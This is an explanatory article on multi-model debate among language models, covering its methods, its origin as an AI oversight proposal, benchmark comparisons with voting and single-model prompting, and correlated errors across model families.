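# Multi-model debate for producing and checking AI-written content, and its limits

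## What is multi-model debate, and how does a run go?

In multi-model debate, two or more language models read and answer each other's arguments before they, or a judge, settle on a text or a verdict. The models may be copies of one system or different systems. The idea comes from a 2018 proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and it spread from 2023, once chatbots could sustain an argument in ordinary language. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition. Their own definition requires at least two AI agents that discuss the same task and can present opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes a model that reviews its own work and a reviewer whose comments get no answer.

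### One call, one draft

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Each use of the model is a call, in which a person or another program sends it some text (the prompt) and the model returns more text. It usually picks each next piece of text at random from the likelier candidates, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The model has no information beyond its training and the prompt, so when two models "debate", a controlling program copies the text one model produced into the other's prompt.

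A single pass is one call to one model, with no critic and no revision. The result can be wrong because models learn from internet text of uncertain accuracy and may state invented facts with confidence, as Du, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. In one of their examples, two copies of the same model gave different birthplaces for the computer scientist Tomas Lozano-Perez, Spain and Cuba. Someone who had made a single call would have seen only one of these answers, with nothing to mark it as doubtful. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes a more public case from February 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first image of a planet outside the solar system. A draft can also be one-sided without containing any false statements,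 for example when the request is for "a paragraph on the success of the new bus lane", which assumes that the lane succeeded.

Asking a model to check its own answer helps less than one might hope. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had models either debate or re-examine their own answers for five rounds, and marked by hand whether each step disagreed with the one before. Models that re-examined their own answers seldom disagreed with the previous step, even when the first answer was wrong. The researchers called this "Degeneration-of-Thought", meaning that once a model has settled on an answer, further reflection produces nothing new. They proposed debate as a remedy because it adds text to the prompt that the model did not write.

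This invented example illustrates both forms of debate. A model drafts a report for a city council and writes, "The bus lane cut journey times by 12 per cent." The source table lists an average journey of 40 minutes before the lane opened and 37 minutes after, a fall of 7.5 per cent. A 12 per cent cut would have brought the average down to 35.2 minutes.

### Peer-revision debate

In peer-revision debate the debaters answer independently, read each other's answers and revise, usually towards agreement. Du and colleagues first circulated their version in 2023. They wanted better reasoning and fewer false facts from existing models, without retraining them and without access to their internal workings. A run goes like this:

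1. Each debater receives the same question and answers it alone.
2. The controlling program gives each debater the answers of all the others, with an instruction to use them in an updated response.
3. Each debater writes a new answer. One such cycle of reading and replying is a round.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds.
5. If the debaters still disagree at the end, the majority answer wins.

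The researchers used three copies of GPT-3.5 and "two rounds" for most of their tests. Their illustrations label the independent first answers as round 1, so "two rounds" seems to mean that each debater answers once and revises once, making six calls in all.

Debate differs from a vote because the debaters see each other's working as well as the final answers. When two copies of a model were asked for 10 + 20 × 23 + 3 − 11 × 18, they first gave the wrong answers 269 and 369. After reading each other's working, both gave the correct answer, 275, which a vote over the first answers could not have produced. The process is cruder for isolated facts. In short biographies of computer scientists, debaters tended to drop details they disagreed on, and when they disagreed about a birthplace, they would settle on one country that was not necessarily correct. Du and colleagues also found their models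 rather "agreeable". A prompt that presented the other answers as mere advice slowed agreement and, on school mathematics, led to better final answers.

In the bus lane example, two debaters receive the sentence and the table and must decide whether the figure is right. Debater A answers, "The average fell from 40 to 37 minutes. Three divided by 40 is 7.5 per cent, so 12 is wrong." Debater B answers, "Journeys became shorter after the lane opened, which matches the sentence, so the figure is right." Each then reads the other's answer. B writes, "I checked the direction of the change but not its size. I also get 7.5 per cent." A writes, "The other answer has no calculation that gives 12, so I keep 7.5." Two debaters who disagree cannot form a majority, so a cautious user would add a judge to read the last messages, though the original method has none. Here the judge writes, "Both debaters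 give 7.5 per cent and the division is correct. The figure should be 7.5, not 12."

The same prompts could produce a worse run. After reading B's response, debater A might write, "The other reviewer finds the sentence consistent with the table, and 12 per cent may come from fuller data. I withdraw my correction." This is conformity, a change of answer towards another debater's that the arguments do not justify, and a judge that looks only for agreement would accept the 12 per cent figure. Or both copies might make a shared error, such as dividing by 37 instead of 40 and reporting 8.1 per cent. The next round could only confirm that error, because neither debater would see a different answer.

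### Assigned-side debate

In assigned-side debate each debater receives a position to defend, and a judge, which may be a person or a model, reads the arguments and gives the verdict. The form descends from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, who had a different aim from Du and colleagues. Developers often train AI systems on human approval: people look at what a system does and reward what they like. This breaks down when a task is too hard for people to tell a good answer from a bad one. The three researchers, then at OpenAI, proposed a game for that situation:

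1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

In this original version, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. It is also a training method, so once training is over, the system can answer without a debate. Later researchers assigned the sides and ran debates at the time of use.

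The whole proposal depends on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose two agents debate where to go on holiday, and one proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first agent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not know about the passport or the expedited service beforehand, and did not need to, because each agent had a reason to bring up whatever would defeat the other's proposal. The judge also had to follow only one line of argument out of the many that bear on the choice.

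Irving and colleagues formalized the intuition by analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means quickly. Alone, H can settle only the questions q that it can compute itself. If one agent may give H a piece of evidence x to check, H can settle whether some x makes H(q, x) true, which covers the class NP, problems whose solutions are easy to check. If an opponent may then reply with y, the first agent wins only if some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every possible y. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play covers PSPACE, all the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

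Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob names that half. Alice splits that half and Bob names the false part again, until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test with almost no counting. Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies because they assume perfect players, and leave it to experiment to determine whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in any given setting. In their modest first experiment, two agents saw a picture of a handwritten digit and argued for different digits by revealing pixels to a weak image classifier. With six pixels, the classifier was right 88.9 per cent of the time with debate and 59.4 per cent without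 it.

In 2023, Liang and colleagues adapted debate to chatbots to keep a model from sticking to its first answer. An affirmative debater answers the question. A negative debater is prompted to disagree with that answer and give its own, with reasons. After each round, a judge model decides whether a correct solution has emerged, and the debate ends if one has. If three rounds pass without one, the judge must extract a final answer from the transcript. One test question was how many turns a circle makes as it rolls once around another circle of three times its radius. The affirmative debater divided the larger circumference by the smaller and got three. The negative debater added the turn that comes from travelling around the larger circle, and the judge correctly chose four. In their translation tests, most debates ended after one round, and forcing them to continue made the translations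 worse.

In the bus-lane example, debater A must now defend the draft sentence and debater B must attack it. A opens, "Buses are faster since the lane opened. Passengers see a gain of 12 per cent in the rush hour." B replies, "The table has two figures, 40 and 37 minutes, which is a fall of 7.5 per cent. It has no rush-hour row." A responds, "The average hides the rush-hour gain, which the operator's data confirm." B answers, "Nobody has supplied those data. The table also gives no reason for the fall, so even the word 'cut' goes too far." The judge rules, "The evidence supports a fall of 7.5 per cent after the lane opened. The sentence is wrong as it stands." In the peer-revision run, neither debater raised the point about the cause. They had a figure to agree on and no incentive to look for further faults.

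The verdict depends heavily on what the judge can see. If it had read only the arguments and not the table, A's confident rush-hour figure might have persuaded it, and researchers have found several ways in which debaters can mislead judges. Irving and colleagues required that agents be unable to lie about the material they reveal from the question or its sources. They remark that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Assigning B to attack the draft creates another risk. If the draft had correctly read "7.5 per cent", B would still have had to attack it, and might have persuaded the judge to report an error that wasn't there, which is a false alarm. If the table had been missing, the judge should have abstained, but Liang and colleagues' judge prompt asks the judge to decide which side is correct and gives it no option to abstain.

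### Three uses

People run debates for different ends, and a good run for one may be a bad run for another.

The most common use of multi-model debate is to answer a question that has a short answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. The debate succeeds if the final answer is right. Motger and colleagues found that most research is on this use, in general knowledge, mathematics and formal reasoning, largely because such answers are easy to score. Agreement between debaters is welcome as long as the answer they agree on is correct.

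When a text is meant to present opposing views, the debaters need to keep disagreeing. Suppose the council asks for a briefing on both sides of whether to keep the bus lane. One debater writes the case for keeping it, and another writes the counterposition, the case against, perhaps based on lost parking and slower car traffic. If they revise until they agree, the briefing no longer presents both sides. An extra model often has to turn the exchange into readable prose. Motger and colleagues call this role the editor, and found it in only 3.3 per cent of the 151 debate designs they catalogued, while 38.4 per cent had a judge. One system in their survey, Debate-to-Write, turns the outcome of a debate into a plan for an argumentative text.

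The third use, which the bus-lane example illustrates, is checking a finished text. The result should be a list of the text's errors or a finding that it has none. In one design that Motger and colleagues describe, evaluators argue for or against the claim that a summary is faithful to its source. In another, a prosecution and a defence hold a trial over whether a news item is fake, and swap sides between rounds. A checker can miss errors or raise false alarms, so evaluating it requires counting both the errors it catches and the false alarms it raises.

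### What debate has to beat

A debate takes several model calls, which a user could put to other uses. The alternative that takes the fewest calls is a single pass, where the model answers once. If that answer is already right, a debate adds more calls and may lead the model to change it to a wrong one.

Self-consistency means asking one model the same question several times, without showing it its other answers, and taking the most frequent answer. Five calls about the bus lane might return 7.5 per cent three times, 8.1 per cent once and "the figure can stand" once, so the method would return 7.5 per cent. It needs answers that can be counted. Five differently worded biographies have no majority, so Du and colleagues left the vote out of their biography test.

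The last alternative to debate is a single critique followed by revision. A model writes a draft, the same model or another one criticises it, and a final call produces the corrected version. This could well be enough for the bus-lane sentence, since a critic that does the division once will find the error. But no model challenges the critique before the revision, so if the critic objects to a correct figure, the final call will probably change it.

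The founding papers reported that debate beat all of these. GPT-3.5 scored 67.0 per cent on Du and colleagues' arithmetic problems in a single pass, 72.1 after reflecting on its own answer, 75.0 with a majority vote and 81.8 with debate. On biographies, where no vote was possible, it scored 66.0 in a single pass, 68.3 with reflection and 73.8 with debate. Liang and colleagues gave the same family of model 200 arithmetic questions with a tempting wrong answer. It got 26.0 per cent right unaided, 27.5 with self-reflection, 29.5 with self-consistency and 37.0 with debate, while the stronger GPT-4 reached 51.0 without debate. These models are now several generations old, and later researchers dispute the gains. The dispute is largely about the equal-budget comparison, which allows debate and the method it is compared with the same number of calls, tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and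 writes) or computing time.

### Products with more than one model

Researcher, the report-writing agent in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, has two features that use models from different companies on the same request. Microsoft announced them in March 2026 in a blog post, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026). In Critique, one model plans the research and writes a draft. Another reviews the draft for the reliability of its sources, its completeness and the support for its claims, then produces an improved report. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, GPT writes and Claude reviews. In Model Council, GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question. The user gets both reports and a judge model's summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each adds. As of August 2026, both features were still available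 only to members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme.

Microsoft tested Critique on 100 research tasks and reported that it scored 2.58 points higher on factual accuracy than Researcher with a single model, and 3.33 points higher on breadth and depth of analysis. GPT-5.2 was the grader, and the announcement doesn't compare Critique with a single model given the same extra computing power.

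GitHub, which Microsoft owns, launched a similar experimental feature for programmers, called Rubber Duck, in April 2026. While one model runs a coding session, a critic model from another company reviews its plans and work. In May, GitHub (2026) added Claude as a reviewer for GPT sessions and upgraded the reviewer for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic returns a structured critique that the coding agent can act on.

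Critique, Rubber Duck and Council are not debate by Motger and colleagues' criteria. In Critique and Rubber Duck, comments go in only one direction, so the process is closer to one critique followed by revision, with a critic model from a different company. Council's two models never read each other's reports, so it resembles two single passes with a reader's guide. Evidence for or against debate therefore does not apply directly to these systems, and good results from them would not show that exchanging arguments helps.

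## Does debate beat asking one model several times?

### What a vote gains without any argument

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and someone asks it five times. If the answers are independent, the probability that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 34.6 per cent. The probability of four right answers is 25.9 per cent and of five 7.8 per cent, so the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. With nine answers, this rises to 73 per cent. The model itself hasn't improved, but it makes some of its mistakes at random, and the other answers outvote them.

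A debate that ends in a vote benefits from the voting, whether or not the discussion improves the models' answers. If a single pass scores 60 per cent and a debate among five copies scores 68, the discussion may have contributed nothing. Researchers have to compare the debate with a vote over independent answers to isolate the discussion's effect, preferably using the same amount of compute for both.

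If a model gets a yes-or-no question right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote of five answers is right 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking once. With more than two options, the right answer only has to be the most common, so 40 per cent can be enough if the wrong answers are spread across the other options. These calculations assume that each answer is independent. A model that always gets the same 60 questions out of 100 right, and always gives the same wrong answers to the other 40, gains nothing from a vote. Debate would be most valuable for errors that recur in every answer, because more votes can't remove them.

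### Separating the vote from the exchange

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured the two effects separately. They gave five copies of a small open model questions from seven benchmarks (standard test sets) covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, everyday reasoning and judgements about chatbot replies. For the vote they counted the five first answers, and for the debate they let the copies revise their answers for two, three or five rounds before counting. Depending on the debate, each copy read all the others' answers, each read only a few, or a central copy combined the answers.

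With Qwen2.5-7B, a single pass averaged 72.1 per cent, the best debate 73.8 and the vote 76.9. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4. The best debates had two rounds after the first answers, so they scored lower than the vote despite using 15 calls to its five. Longer debates usually did worse.

Arithmetic accounts for the whole gap between Qwen's average scores for voting and debate. Its vote scored 99 per cent on that benchmark and its best debate only 76. Over the other six benchmarks, the debate averaged 73.4 per cent and the vote 73.2. For Llama, the vote stayed about two points ahead even without arithmetic. Debate seems to have added little on most tasks and greatly reduced accuracy on arithmetic.

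### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They treat a debater's belief about a question much like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The debater answers by drawing a ball at random, so the chance of each answer is its colour's share of the balls. After reading the others' answers, the debater adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer.

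Suppose the urn holds A balls, and a share p of them stand for the right answer. The debater reads n answers, each right with probability p, and so adds np right balls on average. The expected new share is (Ap + np)/(A + n), which equals p. This makes the share a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but on average stays the same.

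Suppose five debaters each have an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. Each debater adds a matching ball to its urn for each of the five first answers, including its own. On average three answers are right, so the urn goes from 6 right-answer balls out of 10 to 9 out of 15, which is still 60 per cent. If four are right, the share rises to 67 per cent, and if only two are right, it falls to 53 per cent. Over many questions these changes cancel out.

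A vote after this round is right 67.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the 68.3 per cent for a vote on the first answers. The second answers are no longer independent because all five debaters have added the same five balls, so an unlucky first round makes every debater more likely to answer wrongly.

The proof assumes that debaters choose from a fixed list of answers, and that each debater's chance of being right equals the average chance among the debaters it reads. The second assumption holds for identical copies that all read each other. An extension covers debaters that differ from one another by tracking the group as a whole. The most important assumption is that debaters count answers and ignore arguments, so a correct calculation counts the same as a wrong one.

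Du and colleagues' arithmetic example does not fit the urn model. Two copies that started from different wrong answers both reached the right one, whereas in the model they would have gained balls only for the wrong ones. The theorem therefore cannot settle whether debate helps, but it does show that debate helps only if right answers persuade more often than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual debaters stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

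*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the martingale result need not hold for open-ended writing, which has no fixed list of answers to count. Debate could therefore improve writing, but this argument doesn't show that it does. When Choi and colleagues tested debate on news summaries, a score for word overlap with a reference summary rose only slightly, from 27.6 for the best single model to 28.3 after three rounds.

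### Attempts to escape the result

Most proposed fixes bias the debate towards correct answers. Choi and colleagues first did this by freezing a debater's answer as soon as it was correct. Qwen's average rose to between 82 and 84 per cent, but users couldn't apply this method without already knowing the answer. The practical versions used the majority answer in place of the correct one. In one, debaters who agreed with the majority kept their answer, and in the other, each debater adopted the majority answer with a probability of 30 per cent. These debates averaged about 74 to 76 per cent, better than ordinary debate but still below a plain vote without debate.

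Other researchers have looked for different ways to pull debaters towards the correct answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives more weight to confident debaters, which helps if they are right more often. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes training that makes a model's private critique of the exchange lean towards the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) puts one debater in charge while the others criticise its reasoning. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, report a proof that debate among judges beats a static vote. Theorems with opposite conclusions can both be valid when they rest on different assumptions about how debaters respond to each other, so the question still has to be tested by experiment.

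*Breaking the Martingale Curse* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most elaborate method. Before reading the current arguments, each debater privately states the probability it assigns to each answer and predicts the average of the others' probabilities. The program scores the prediction as 1 minus its squared error and multiplies the debater's weight by exp(η × score), where η sets how fast the weights change. The idea is that someone who recognizes a common mistake also knows that most people will make it.

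For example, four debaters might be certain of answer D and expect everyone to agree, while a fifth is certain of C and expects the others to choose D. For each of the four, a quarter of its peers' belief went to C, so its squared error is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 and its score is 0.875. The fifth predicted its peers exactly and scores 1. With η = 1, the fifth debater's weight grows about 13 per cent faster than the others' in each round.

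This scoring rewards debaters for knowing what the others believe, whether or not their own answers are right. A debater with a wrong minority opinion who knows that few others share it would score as well as one whose minority opinion is right. The proof rules this out by assuming that the dissenter is right. The experiment also favors the method, because Liu and colleagues tested only questions that a single model had consistently failed, so there were few right answers that debate could have changed to wrong ones.

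With GPT-4o-mini, the vote averaged 19.0 per cent on these questions, ordinary debate 28.6 and the new method a reported 49.9. But the new method's six benchmark scores average 43.3, so its gain over the best ordinary debate is about 14 points, not the 20 claimed. With the much larger Qwen3-235B, the vote scored 43.3 per cent and ordinary debate 47.5, but a single pass scored 52.8. The new method scored 62.7 with two rounds and 53.0 with five.

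### Debate against stronger rivals

Soon after debate was introduced, Smit and colleagues reported in *Should We Be Going MAD?* (2023) that it did not reliably beat other ways of combining several answers, though they tested it mainly on medical questions. Zhang, Cui and colleagues ran a much broader test in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2025). They tested five debate methods, including those of Du and colleagues and Liang and colleagues, on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They ran each benchmark with four models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1), which makes 36 settings for each method. A debate normally took six model calls.

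The main comparison was with chain-of-thought, a single call with an instruction to think step by step. No debate method significantly beat it in more than 20 per cent of the settings, and Liang and colleagues' method never did. Self-consistency did better still. On general-knowledge questions with GPT-4o-mini, for example, chain-of-thought scored 80.7 per cent, self-consistency 82.1 and Du and colleagues' debate 74.7. Competition mathematics was an exception, with the same debate method scoring 75.4 per cent and self-consistency 74.0.

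Zhang and colleagues also reproduced the earlier successes. With GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a bare prompt in 34 of 45 comparisons, so some of debate's reputation probably comes from being compared with weak alternatives. But their own comparison put debate at a disadvantage, because two of the five methods, including Du and colleagues', did not tell the debaters to think step by step. When the researchers added that instruction, debate improved.

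They also counted how many wrong answers each debate method corrected and how many right answers it spoiled. Some methods did a lot of both, while the more cautious ones did less of both. As a remedy, they had each debater use either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, chosen at random for every message. This raised the average for Du and colleagues' method to 76.7 per cent, from 74.3 with GPT-4o-mini alone and 69.9 with Llama alone. The researchers compared this result with 72.5, the average of the two models under chain-of-thought. But a user who has both models would choose the better one, and GPT-4o-mini with chain-of-thought averages 77.0 over the nine benchmarks, with one call per question.

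Counting calls can still be unfair, because one call may involve much more reasoning than another. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) set an equal limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model generates while reasoning before it answers. They used questions that require combining several facts. The single model could use the whole limit on one line of reasoning. In the debate, two debaters answered and criticised each other within the same total, and a further call chose the final answer.

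Averaged over four models and two benchmarks, a single model scored 41.8 per cent with 1,000 thinking tokens, and debate scored 38.8 per cent. With 10,000 tokens they scored almost the same, at 42.6 and 42.0 per cent. Debate was clearly ahead only with 100 tokens, when the models hardly reason.

The one important exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, on MuSiQue, the harder benchmark. There, debate beat the ordinary single pass at every limit from 500 tokens upwards, scoring 47.0 per cent against 41.9 at 5,000 tokens. This may not be a true equal-budget comparison, because Gemini models tended to stop thinking well before the limit in a single call and produced more visible reasoning when the work was split over several calls. When Tran and Kiela prompted the single model to analyse the question at more length, it scored 45.5 per cent.

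Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single model to do well. In a debate, the final call works from messages that other calls produced from a fuller context. By a standard theorem of information theory, those messages cannot contain more information about the right answer than the context does. As Tran and Kiela acknowledge, the conclusion follows only if a model makes perfect use of its context. The argument also covers only information, and a model can have all the information it needs for a long calculation and still get it wrong. Tran and Kiela did not test debate against a vote. In their "ensemble", several models answer independently, but a judge picks the winner.

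Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) found debate slightly ahead at equal compute, although a larger single model did better.

The most closely matched comparison of debate and voting is in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), which tested 23 open models, most of them small. In each debate, three copies of a model answered and then revised twice, giving nine responses. The vote used nine independent answers from the same model. Averaged over two mathematics and two knowledge benchmarks, a single answer scored 80.4 per cent, debate 84.4 and the vote 84.8. The only clear difference in accuracy between debate and the vote was on common-sense questions, where the vote led by 2.3 points. Debate took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because each debater has to read what the others wrote.

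Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that could affect other studies. A long debate may fill the limited space a model has for text and leave no room for an answer, and the scoring program then counts the empty reply as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate at first trailed the vote by 1.84 points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 points after they reran the affected debates with more room.

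### More favourable results

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three debate methods on seven text benchmarks with five models. Du and colleagues' method beat a vote over five answers with four of the five models, but the margins were small. Llama 3.1 8B gained most, scoring 53.9 per cent with debate and 52.6 with the vote. GPT-4o-mini gained half a point, or fewer than 20 of about 3,500 questions, and the one model that did worse lost 0.2 points. The methods also used different amounts of computation, since the vote used five answers, while the three debaters also read each other's answers and revised their own.

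Even so, these results are more favourable to debate than Zhang and colleagues' were, and they depend heavily on the protocol. Liang and colleagues' method, which assigns each debater a side, did worse than a plain single pass with every model. With Llama, it scored 38.2 per cent, compared with 51.0 for the single pass. Li and colleagues conclude that cooperation works better than opposition, but a cooperative method that gave each debater a different style of reasoning also scored below the plain single pass on these text tasks. Some designs combine cooperation and opposition. For example, a prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assigns opposing sides but asks debaters to accept valid points.

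*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains on a legal task, in which the model reads one or more articles of Japanese law and decides whether a statement follows from them. For example, the law lets an adult under guardianship buy daily necessities, so the statement that the guardian can cancel such a purchase is false. Three debaters with different expert roles either argued towards a consensus or discussed the case for a fixed number of rounds and then ranked the answers in a vote. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

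| Model | Single pass | Vote of three | Debate to consensus | Debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 |

Debate helped the two mid-ranked models, hurt the weakest and made no difference to the strongest. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that weak debaters agree with each other's mistakes, while a strong model has few mistakes left to correct. That is plausible, but the pattern rests on four models and 264 questions, and the vote was a weak comparison. It used only three answers, generated at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time. Voting over such similar answers can't correct many errors, and here it scored almost the same as a single pass. The debaters' expert roles might also explain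 part of the gain. A vote over nine answers that varied more, with the same roles, would show how much the discussion itself contributed.

### What could reconcile the findings

Whether debate looks better than a single model depends a good deal on how the single model is used. Debate usually beats one answer given without special prompting, so a study that makes only this comparison will report a success. Debate loses much of its lead when the single model is told to think step by step, and it does about as well as a vote over the same number of answers from one model.

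The exchange may still improve answers. Ferreira and colleagues found that debaters changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6 per cent of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0 per cent, a small drift towards the truth that a strict martingale would not have. But a vote over the same number of independent responses was correct at least as often. To beat voting, debate has to improve the answers by more than it loses through having fewer independent ones, and in these tests the gain and the loss were roughly equal.

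The number of rounds also matters. In a separate test with teams of different models, Ferreira and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 84.6 to 87.2 per cent after the first exchange and then stay flat through five rounds. Choi and colleagues saw scores fall in most of their longer debates, and Nguyen and colleagues found that extra rounds hurt while extra debaters helped. Results from five-round debates are therefore weak evidence about a single exchange. Conformity is one possible reason for the decline in longer debates.

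The comparison also depends on how often the model gets the questions wrong. If it is nearly always right, debate can do little except turn right answers into wrong ones, and if it makes the same mistake every time, voting can't correct it. Liu and colleagues chose questions with such repeated mistakes and found that, with GPT-4o-mini, ordinary debate did much better than voting. Getting that advantage in practice requires recognising such questions in advance, without knowing the answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* describes a system that attempts this by starting a debate only when it seems likely to help.

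It is less clear whether these results apply to the strongest current models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because the best ones already score so highly on common benchmarks that debate has nothing left to improve. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that debate's gains disappear as models get better, but in Tran and Kiela's test, debate did best with the strongest model on the harder benchmark. Settling this would require comparing debate with a vote that uses the same amount of compute, on questions that today's best models often get wrong.

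Ferreira and colleagues also tested writing, where a simple vote is impossible. They had models write short biographies of computer scientists and checked the claims against reference articles. Of the verifiable claims, 54.6 per cent were correct in a single pass and 55.6 per cent after debate. Nine biographies written independently and scored as a pool reached 64.6 per cent, but they would still need to be combined into one usable biography.

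## Does it help to use different models instead of copies of one?

Most of the debates described so far used copies of one model. Copies have the same knowledge gaps, so they can confirm each other's mistakes, as when both debaters in the bus-lane example divided by 37. A model from another company might have divided by 40. For the same reason, some designers check a text with an auditor from another model family.

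Using different models helps only if they fail on different questions. Developers train their models on much of the same internet text with similar methods, so different models may have learned the same mistakes.

### What a shared misconception costs

Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so a majority vote is right 78.4 per cent of the time.

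Now suppose that all three models share a misconception that makes them wrong on the same 20 per cent of the questions. On the rest they err independently, and each is right 87.5 per cent of the time. Each model still scores 70 per cent overall (0.8 × 0.875), so the misconception can't be detected from their scores. The majority is right on 95.7 per cent of the questions that the misconception doesn't affect, or 76.6 per cent of all questions. Five such models would reach 78.7 per cent, compared with 83.7 per cent for five independent ones. Adding more models with the same misconception can't raise the majority's score above 80 per cent.

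Copies of one model would probably share more errors than different models would. If three copies all failed on the same 25 per cent of questions and still scored 70 per cent each, their vote would reach 74.0 per cent. Using different models instead would gain 2.6 points, because all three would fail together on fewer questions.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have led them to agree a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42.3 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent expected by chance. A model from Google and one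 from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

More accurate models had more errors in common, even after allowing for developer and size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models after correcting for how often two accurate models agree simply because both are right. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers.

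Faulty answer keys may explain part of this trend. When the key is wrong, two models that give the correct answer are marked as making the same mistake, and such cases make up a larger share of the best models' errors because those models make few real ones. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) suggests that faulty keys are not the main cause, at least for rough numerical estimates. The 15 small models it tested tended to err on the same items in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 by the more robust measures. Removing the 5.5 per cent of items with suspect keys changed the average error per item by only about 5 per cent.

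Shared errors also distort judging, because a judge model that would have given the same wrong answer as a debater will mark that answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was ten percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B when both answered the questions as multiple choice.

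These two studies used models from 2025 or earlier. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2 per cent). Some of these failures may be marking errors, since the best model scored only 83.6 per cent and Chen acknowledges that the automatic marking can penalise wordy answers.

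For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. But when Chen removed the options from 79 such questions, every model failed on 10 of them. With so many models and so few options, at least one model will usually pick the right answer by luck, so multiple-choice tests can hide gaps in knowledge that all the models share. People who use debate to write or check text rarely have a list of possible answers to give the models.

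If every model starts with a wrong answer, choosing among their answers can't give a right one. Debate can reach the right answer only by producing one that no debater gave at first, as in an example from Du and colleagues where two wrong sums led to a correct one.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer to 6 of 198 science questions and to none of 530 mathematics problems. On one question, all four gave an energy per mole when the key gave it per gram, which is the same quantity in different units. On another, they all made the same mistaken assumption and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

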